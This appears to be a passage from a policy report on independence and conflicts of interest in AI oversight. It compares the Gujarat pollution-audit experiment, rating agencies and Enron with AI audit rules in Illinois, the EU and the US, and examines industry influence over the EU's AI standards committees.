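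## Audits required by law: who chooses and pays the auditor

A legally required audit may not be honest if the company hires and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's fee, and other companies may hear about it and hire a more lenient auditor. Lawmakers have faced this problem with credit rating agencies and accounting firms. They mostly responded by supervising those firms more closely, but still let the companies being assessed pay them.

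### Rating agencies and Enron

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold bundles of mortgages and other debts paid the credit rating agencies that judged how safe the bundles were. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how such payments affect ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged the bundles more accurately than the staff who dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake, which a difference in method would not easily explain.

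In accounting, the best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits, and made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not include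 this in the Act.

New York's attorney general negotiated a smaller change in 2008, when the rating agencies agreed to charge for ratings upfront. An agency is then paid even if the client dislikes the rating, though the client can still choose another agency next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted in any such market that had fundamentally changed the auditors' incentives.

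### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The audits were unreliable even though the scheme already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Several of the best-regarded auditors had cut back or closed their audit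 businesses because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit, according to the longer report that Duflo and colleagues wrote for a funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that fell under the part of the scheme that private firms audit. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform made four changes:

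- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

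Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| Readings | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that fell in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |
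| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors working under it still reported too many readings just under the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it.

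Of the 34 audit firms, 15 worked under both the old and the new rules in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. This is the strongest evidence that the rules mattered, since a firm's skill and honesty presumably don't change from one plant to the next. It makes it less likely that the reform only appeared to work because better auditors volunteered for the new system, which paid more.

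Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, and the estimate dropped to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities after more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit, but after fewer than 10% of readings only slightly over it.

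A second experiment on an overlapping group of plants more than doubled government inspections, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the inspections had little effect because they rarely led to costly penalties.

The researchers introduced three of the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the study. They argue that each would be weak alone, because a plant could bribe a better-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who faces checks would still value a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. The accuracy bonus came a year later. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it started, but this comparison was not randomised.

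Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) reports that the regulator approved random assignment and fixed fees in 2012 and included them in a revised scheme in 2015. 3ie helped fund the study, so it has an interest in showing that the study had influence. Its report of the approval also doesn't show how widely the regulator applied the new rules.

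### What may not carry over to AI

The legal limit for airborne particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could check a reading within a couple of weeks. An AI auditor, by contrast, usually has to judge whether a company followed its own safety procedures, or whether its tests were good enough. If a second auditor disagrees, that doesn't show which of them is wrong, so a bonus for accuracy could reward auditors for guessing what the second one will say.

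A regulator could start with the parts of an AI audit that can be rechecked. For example, a second team can rerun a test on a saved version of the model, or use the logs to confirm that the company finished a risk assessment before releasing the product.

Another difference is that auditors in Gujarat often made up numbers, while the worry about AI evaluators is mostly that they will choose an easier test or soften the wording of a finding. If much of that bias is unconscious, as Cain's experiments on advisers suggest, changing who pays may reduce it less than it would reduce fabrication. It could still help, because an assigned auditor has less reason to please the company.

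Random assignment would offer less protection in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor would meet the same few clients repeatedly. Learning a developer's systems could also take months, compared with a one-day visit to a dye works. Duflo and colleagues expect that assignments longer than a year may work better in complex settings such as financial auditing.

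Honest audit reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on them. An AI law that improves audits without attaching penalties to the findings may produce better reports but little change in how companies behave.

### The Illinois law

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations must hire an auditor every year. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety information but not to have it audited. New York had at first passed a measure similar to Illinois's, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

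The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own published safety framework and assesses its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that the process works. This improves on self-reporting, but the audit also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict and specific one.

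The Act's rules on money are good but limited. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must list conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. But the developer picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions no requirement to rotate auditors and no ban on the developer hiring the auditor's staff after the audit.

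Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that auditors need technical expertise in AI safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors have had very little time to agree on such standards, compared with decades for financial auditors, so a developer may be able to choose among auditors with quite different ideas of what an audit involves.

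The auditor's access is one of the law's stronger points. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The state receives only a redacted report, but the developer must keep the full one while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones, but a bad report doesn't trigger a penalty automatically. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial, so the publicity from a bad report probably matters more than the penalty.

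### Europe's two routes

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models bring in outside evaluators themselves. Separately, the Act lets the European Commission appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

The Code asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) interpret "best practice" as little more than being able to question the model and see its answers. On that reading, a company could follow the Code while showing evaluators almost nothing of how the model works. Evaluators also get little time, as when Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security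 Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code also excuses a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards a half-hearted search.

Under the Commission's route, the company doesn't choose the auditor. A draft regulation of March 2026 would require the Commission to consider whether an expert has shared owners, managers, staff, resources or contracts with a provider in the previous 12 months. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, objects that these criteria need only be "taken into account", that they omit research funding and free computing, and that experts don't have to declare their interests. The EU's medicines agency looks back three years at employment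 in the industry, and its food safety agency asks for declarations covering five years. The draft would let the Commission order a company to switch off logging that could track the evaluation, so that the company couldn't watch the test and adjust.

The table sets these rules beside the Gujarat reform.

| Question | Gujarat reform | Illinois | EU Code of Practice | Commission's own evaluation (March 2026 draft) |
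| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | Normally the developer, though some evaluators refuse payment | Presumably the Commission |
| Which ties count? | The plant has no say over the auditor or the fee | Financial interests in either direction, and fees that depend on results | A general requirement of independence | Ownership, staff and contracts over 12 months, as factors to consider |
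| Who sees the report? | The regulator and the plant | The public and the state, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's own report | The Commission, with no duty to publish |
| What follows a bad one? | Fines, closure or loss of utilities, mostly for the worst polluters | Penalties of up to $3 million, if the attorney general acts | Nothing automatic | Enforcement proceedings and possible fines |

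### California, the White House and Congress

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 would regulate the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That makes certification valuable, so if developers can choose among several certifiers, each certifier has a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did. AB 1405 would require auditors who do audits under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. This register could make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't change who hires them.

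The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these because it is voluntary. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that dislikes its auditor's report can replace the auditor without breaking any law.

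The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would instead require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The company would neither choose nor hire the evaluator, but the harder question would then be whether the evaluator is independent of the government. If a federal law passes, Illinois would let developers follow federal audit rules in place of its own, but only if those rules are at least as strict.

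### Proposals that go further

Assignment by a regulator has the best evidence behind it, but it needs several qualified candidates. Suppose six firms can audit a frontier developer. Two of them sell consulting to the company, one shares an investor with it, and one is fully booked. The regulator would have only two firms to choose from, and the company could easily guess which one it would get. Assignment would still be better than letting the company choose, because neither firm would have to please the company to get the job. Three-year assignments would give the auditor time to learn the systems and make it harder for the company to wait for a friendlier auditor.

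A levy would take control of payment away from the company. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose depends on companies agreeing to join, but a state can require them to pay. Illinois already charges large developers a share of its agency's running costs, so it could add audit fees to the bill. As an invented example, suppose five developers each need a $4 million audit, and a second team rechecks a fifth of the work for another $0.8 million per developer. The total is $24 million, or $4.8 million each if split equally. That is just under 1% of revenue for a developer at the threshold, so charging by revenue would be fairer. The example suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. The regulator should also set a fee that covers a thorough audit, since cheap audits were part of the problem in Gujarat.

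Compulsory rotation looks much less promising by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting, because an auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another. Rotation also means losing what the auditor has learned. It makes more sense alongside assignment, where it can help keep auditors from growing too close to a company over many years.

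Banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit is cheaper and addresses the conflict of interest Andersen had at Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant. The ban should apply to each client separately, so that a firm can advise one developer and audit another. A total ban on consulting would drive out small specialists that need the income. In a market with five or six large clients, though, even a per-client ban could disqualify a firm from much of the available work.

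The best argument against applying every restriction at once is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Uuk proposes a phased rule for the Commission's experts. Until August 2028, people could move straight from AI companies into evaluation if they had no current ties to any provider. After that, a conflicting tie to any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. Older ties to the company under evaluation, going back three years, would count against them but not automatically disqualify them. From the start, experts would publish their interests and not take jobs at AI companies for a year after their appointment.

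This is a sensible compromise if "current ties" includes unsold shares. Higher pay funded by a levy, or multi-year appointments, could attract some of the people whom the one-year ban on new jobs would otherwise put off.

Rechecking an audit takes fewer experts than doing a full second one, so Illinois could start with rechecks in 2028, while developers still choose their own auditors. The state would need the unredacted report, the saved test results and a small team with no ties to the developer or the auditor. If the team found that some auditors were consistently too lenient, the state would have good reason to start choosing the auditors itself.

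## Standards bodies: who writes the technical rules

An auditor needs something to check a company against. In Illinois, this is the developer's own safety framework. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on harmonised standards. The Act requires the risks that remain after a provider's safety measures to be acceptable, but legislators left a committee of experts, many of whom work for companies that sell AI, to work out what that means in practice.

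The standards matter more because providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A provider can follow the standard, check its own work and start selling without any outsider checking the product.

### From a request to a legal presumption

The European Commission described most of the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

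1. The Commission asks one or more of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write the standards. It sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025.
2. A technical committee drafts them. CEN and CENELEC had set up theirs, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. Its experts work in five groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and not for a country.
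3. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, each run a "mirror committee" that agrees a national position. Only the national delegations can vote in JTC 21.
4. CEN and CENELEC put the finished draft out for a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks whether the approved standard covers what the Act requires. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, under Article 40 of the Act, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.
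6. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The first AI Act standard to be referenced in the Official Journal was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider must run. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*), and the Commission announced the reference on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The remaining AI Act standards should follow by early 2027.

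The Commission controls the request for standards and the final check, but not the drafting. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, but they have no vote and take no part in the drafting. It considers the technical content the responsibility of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But it can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and it can raise problems before the standard is finished. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found, among other things, that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail.

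The Commission had used the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY has several people on JTC 21 and works for companies with an interest in the result. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about this, the Commission said that EY would not assess the AI standards, and it has since given the job to its own staff. This removed the conflict of interest instead of just disclosing it, though it takes up some officials' time.

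### Why so many of the experts work for companies

A company that pays a membership fee to the standards body of a country where it has an office can then ask to join that country's delegation. A small German firm can join DIN, the German body, while Google can join DIN, its French counterpart AFNOR and several others, and argue for the same position in each.

Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies also pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to declare their clients. One anonymous expert watched people from seven countries make very similar points before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw an expert representing one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another. Nobody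 knows how often one company is represented through several countries.

Most of the companies' advantage comes from having more time and money. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. An expert from one non-profit waited nine months for access to the committee's documents, and then had to deal with people who had worked on standards for twenty years. Drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company can submit its existing internal policy on the subject, which everyone else then edits. The company has less to change if the final standard stays close to that policy.

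There are also good reasons to include companies. Their engineers know how the systems work, and without them the committee might write a robustness test that nobody can run. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards.

The few national bodies that publish their members' names have similar proportions. Industry makes up more than half of AFNOR's AI committee, and civil society makes up 4%. At the British Standards Institution, which still takes part in European standards work after Brexit, over half the 89 members come from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members come from industry.

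These lists probably understate the companies' influence, because many members do little. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require the head to present the position the national committee agreed on, but the head can still influence how the committee reaches it. Microsoft also co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November.

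### What the January 2025 study counted

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no answer. It then searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. It sorted the resulting 143 names by employer.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
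| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | 29 | 20% |

The study's main finding is that 55% of the people it identified represented corporations or consultancies. Corporate representatives alone were not a majority. Counting consultants as industry is reasonable if AI companies pay them, but some may work for hospitals or ministries, and the committee doesn't require them to disclose their clients.

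The 143 are also only part of the committee. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. If there were 300, the industry share could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the missing members came from industry, to 78%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the sample alone can't establish a majority. Some members also have more reason than others to advertise their role, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a difference. A consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a trade union official has little to gain from it.

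The count does not fully support the subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. Together they make up about 15 people, or a tenth of the sample. They may well be among the most active members, but the numbers don't show whether they are.

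The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other experts on this committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature" of technical work. It also said that civil society clearly had more experts on this committee than on the committees for other safety laws. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

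New members could explain some of the difference, and so could the definition of "independents". If the study's 24 consultants counted as independent, the non-industry share of its sample would rise from 45% to 62%. The questionnaire came from a task group chaired by a trade union representative, so it is unlikely to be a whitewash. But the results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check how the task group classified people or how many replied.

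Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, did not dispute that companies have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". He also said global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones.

These figures don't show whether companies changed the text. They count an engineer who drafts half a standard and a lecturer who never attends as one person each. Measuring influence would require comparing each company's proposals with the final wording, and JTC 21 doesn't publish the proposals.

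### The international committee and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

International standards on AI come from a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined it, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. European bodies are supposed to give priority to international standards that meet European requirements. Most of the 11 documents that JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, had published by June 2025 came from ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

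A company can shape a European standard before the European committee starts work, and it will meet fewer critics at the international level, where the four groups that the EU funds to represent the public have no automatic right to take part.

An expert who sat on both committees said that large technology companies, especially American ones, pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, to serve as the AI Act's standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee edited both it and the corresponding item in JTC 21. Other experts objected that it dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act regulates products. The standard also covers risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act covers. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company might have weighed harm to people's rights against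 its own profit.

The companies lost the argument. JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The result was EN 18286. But the argument delayed the start of work on the new standard by more than a year. According to the same expert, nobody on the international committee had questioned the definition of risk until Europeans had to apply it to a law.

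This is only one case, and the mismatch was easy to see. An official who compares a standard with the Act will notice if the standard protects the wrong party, but is less likely to notice if a test threshold is 5% too lenient.

Governments also compete for influence over technical standards. In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality developed under Chinese leadership, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Adoption alone would not give the standard legal force under the AI Act, because the presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal.

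### Funded seats

The EU's main attempt to balance the committees is Regulation 1025/2012, which gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in European standards work. The EU funds one organisation to represent each of these interests. The grants below are annual averages and cover all subjects, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
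| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The four organisations cannot vote on drafts, but their seats have let SBS run the working group that handles several of the main standards and let ANEC respond to company proposals as they are made. The grants are small, however. Together they come to about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover every European standard on every subject, from toys to lifts.

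Small Business Standards (SBS), which has the largest grant, also represents businesses, some of which presumably sell AI. Small firms need protection from standards that only a multinational can afford to follow, but on how strict a test should be, their interests may be closer to Microsoft's than to a job applicant's. If the aim is to balance sellers against the people their products affect, SBS belongs with the sellers.

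All four also depend on the Commission, which judges the finished standards. This doesn't seem to have silenced ETUC, whose representative Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights.

Other groups have to find their own way in. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, joined through the British Standards Institution in March 2026 and has proposed definitions and tests for watermarks on AI-generated images. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (WITNESS, 2026) says that participants are overwhelmingly company representatives and that civil society is "barely there".

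### Rules on balance and disclosure

The law on balanced representation sets no minimum share for any interest group. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of interested groups. They can meet this duty by describing their efforts, even if each group's share never changes.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including public affiliations and a requirement that consultants name their clients. The Commission refused, arguing that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

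That is a good reason not to exclude companies, but it doesn't count against requiring people to say whom they work for. The American cardiology bodies described earlier let experts with conflicts of interest speak but not vote, and medical journals publish authors with conflicts who declare their ties. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

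The platform that JTC 21 uses currently lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer, so the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the affiliations. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. One expert from a non-profit interpreted the rules as barring even discussion of who was on the committee.

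Confidential discussions have some benefit, since engineers may speak more freely if rivals can't quote them. But publishing a list of members and their employers doesn't reveal what anyone said. The British, French and Dutch bodies already publish such lists for their own AI committees, so it is hard to see why the European committee can't.

After a first exchange with the Commission, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote on 30 April 2026 that important questions remained about the transparency of the process, including the lack of public agendas, minutes and lists of members (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for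 AI*, 2026), but her recommendations are not binding.

### Free access to the finished text

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell standards, so for years people had to pay to read rules with legal effect. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards form part of EU law.

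The judgment helps people who want to check a standard, but disclosure comes too late to affect who writes it. In the Commission's view, the duty to disclose a standard begins only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the duty now covers EN 18286 but not the drafts still in progress. The Commission also says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho pointed out that the court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

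Outsiders can see a draft at the public enquiry. Before that, anyone following the work needed access to the meetings or had to piece together fragments of minutes, according to a contributor to the AI Standards Hub who has built a free website to track each standard's progress.

### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as the standards. As passed in 2024, the Act allows this when, for example, the standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Commission officials would then write the rules, much as staff at the American standards agency NIST write its guidance, and company experts could advise but not vote.

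The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Meanwhile, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. One reason for caution is that officials have less technical knowledge than the committee, and a badly designed test could be worse than a lenient one. The Commission also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry, so it would have its own conflict of interest if it wrote the rules, though a milder one than the companies have.

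The Commission's power is still useful as a threat, because a company that blocks agreement in JTC 21 risks ending up with a text it has no vote on. But the threat works only if companies believe it, and by early 2026 the Commission had said it wasn't planning to act, even though the standards were already late.

### What the delays did to the balance

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. Its research centre, the JRC, reported in 2024 that drafting was slower than expected because members found it hard to agree on the scope of the work. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the work so that international standards would be used instead. They offered no proof, and a committee with hundreds of members can be slow on a new subject even if nobody is delaying it.

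In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional and temporary measures to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft with a positive public enquiry skips the national bodies' formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of JTC 21 warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

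The shortcut hurts public-interest groups more than it hurts companies. Groups without a vote rely on comments, and a comment held over to the next version has no effect on the first, which already gives companies their presumption of conformity. Smaller drafting groups also favour organisations that can spare an expert full-time. CEN and CENELEC should at least publish the names and employers of these groups' members, since a handful of experts now have more influence than the hundreds on the full committee.

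Legislators then moved the deadlines through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement start on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date of August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Even if nobody delayed the standards on purpose, every provider on the committee has now learned that slow progress can postpone its own obligations.

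The extra time also removes much of the reason for the shortcut. If the remaining standards arrive by early 2027, CEN and CENELEC could answer the comments on them and then hold formal votes well before December.

### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind chatbots, the EU instead had the voluntary Code of Practice drafted in 2024 and 2025, for use until harmonised standards exist. The Code covers transparency, copyright and safety measures, including the outside evaluations described earlier.

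The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

| Question | JTC 21 | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the text? | Committee members, many of them company employees | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
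| Who approves it? | National standards bodies, then the Commission | The chairs, then the Commission |
| What do large companies get that others don't? | A place in several national delegations | Private workshops with the chairs |
| What can the public read before the end? | The draft at the enquiry | Several successive drafts |

Corporate Europe Observatory objected to the workshops, where model developers met the chairs and vice-chairs without other participants. It expected developers to do most of the work there. It wrote this in January 2025, before the chairs had finished the Code, so it couldn't compare developers' requests with the final text. The chairs had reason to listen to developers, because nobody else knew how these models behave in development. But a developer could tell the chairs that a measure was too expensive or technically impossible, and no independent engineer would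 be there to disagree.

The chairs had to be independent, and none worked for a model developer. But a professor with no industry job can still have a company grant, free computing credits or a hope of early access to the next model. Chairs should declare any such ties from the past three years in as much detail as medical authors do, and the declarations should be published with the draft.

With those two changes, the Code's method would suit parts of JTC 21's work better than the current method. Company engineers could still explain what is feasible, but someone with no stake in a threshold would write the clause that sets it. The workshops need a smaller fix. The AI Office could publish who attended and what they asked for, or invite an engineer from a consumer group to sit in.

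## Government institutes, advisers and grants

If officials rather than company engineers wrote the technical rules for AI, the rules would still come from an interested party. In June 2026, for example, a British minister told the House of Lords that no government took "AI sovereignty and security" more seriously. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister cited as evidence the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, and a £1.6 billion investment in "sovereign" AI, £500 million of it directly in British AI firms. The American government is an investor too, as well as a major customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a month later the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

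Government money has advantages over company money. A ministry doesn't lose sales when a model fails a safety test, and voters can remove ministers. How much a government's interests affect its testing depends on the subject. Official testers have good reason to be strict about AI systems that help hackers or terrorists, because ministers get the blame for attacks. They have much less reason to look hard at software that the police or the tax office has already bought.

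### Two institutes with very different budgets

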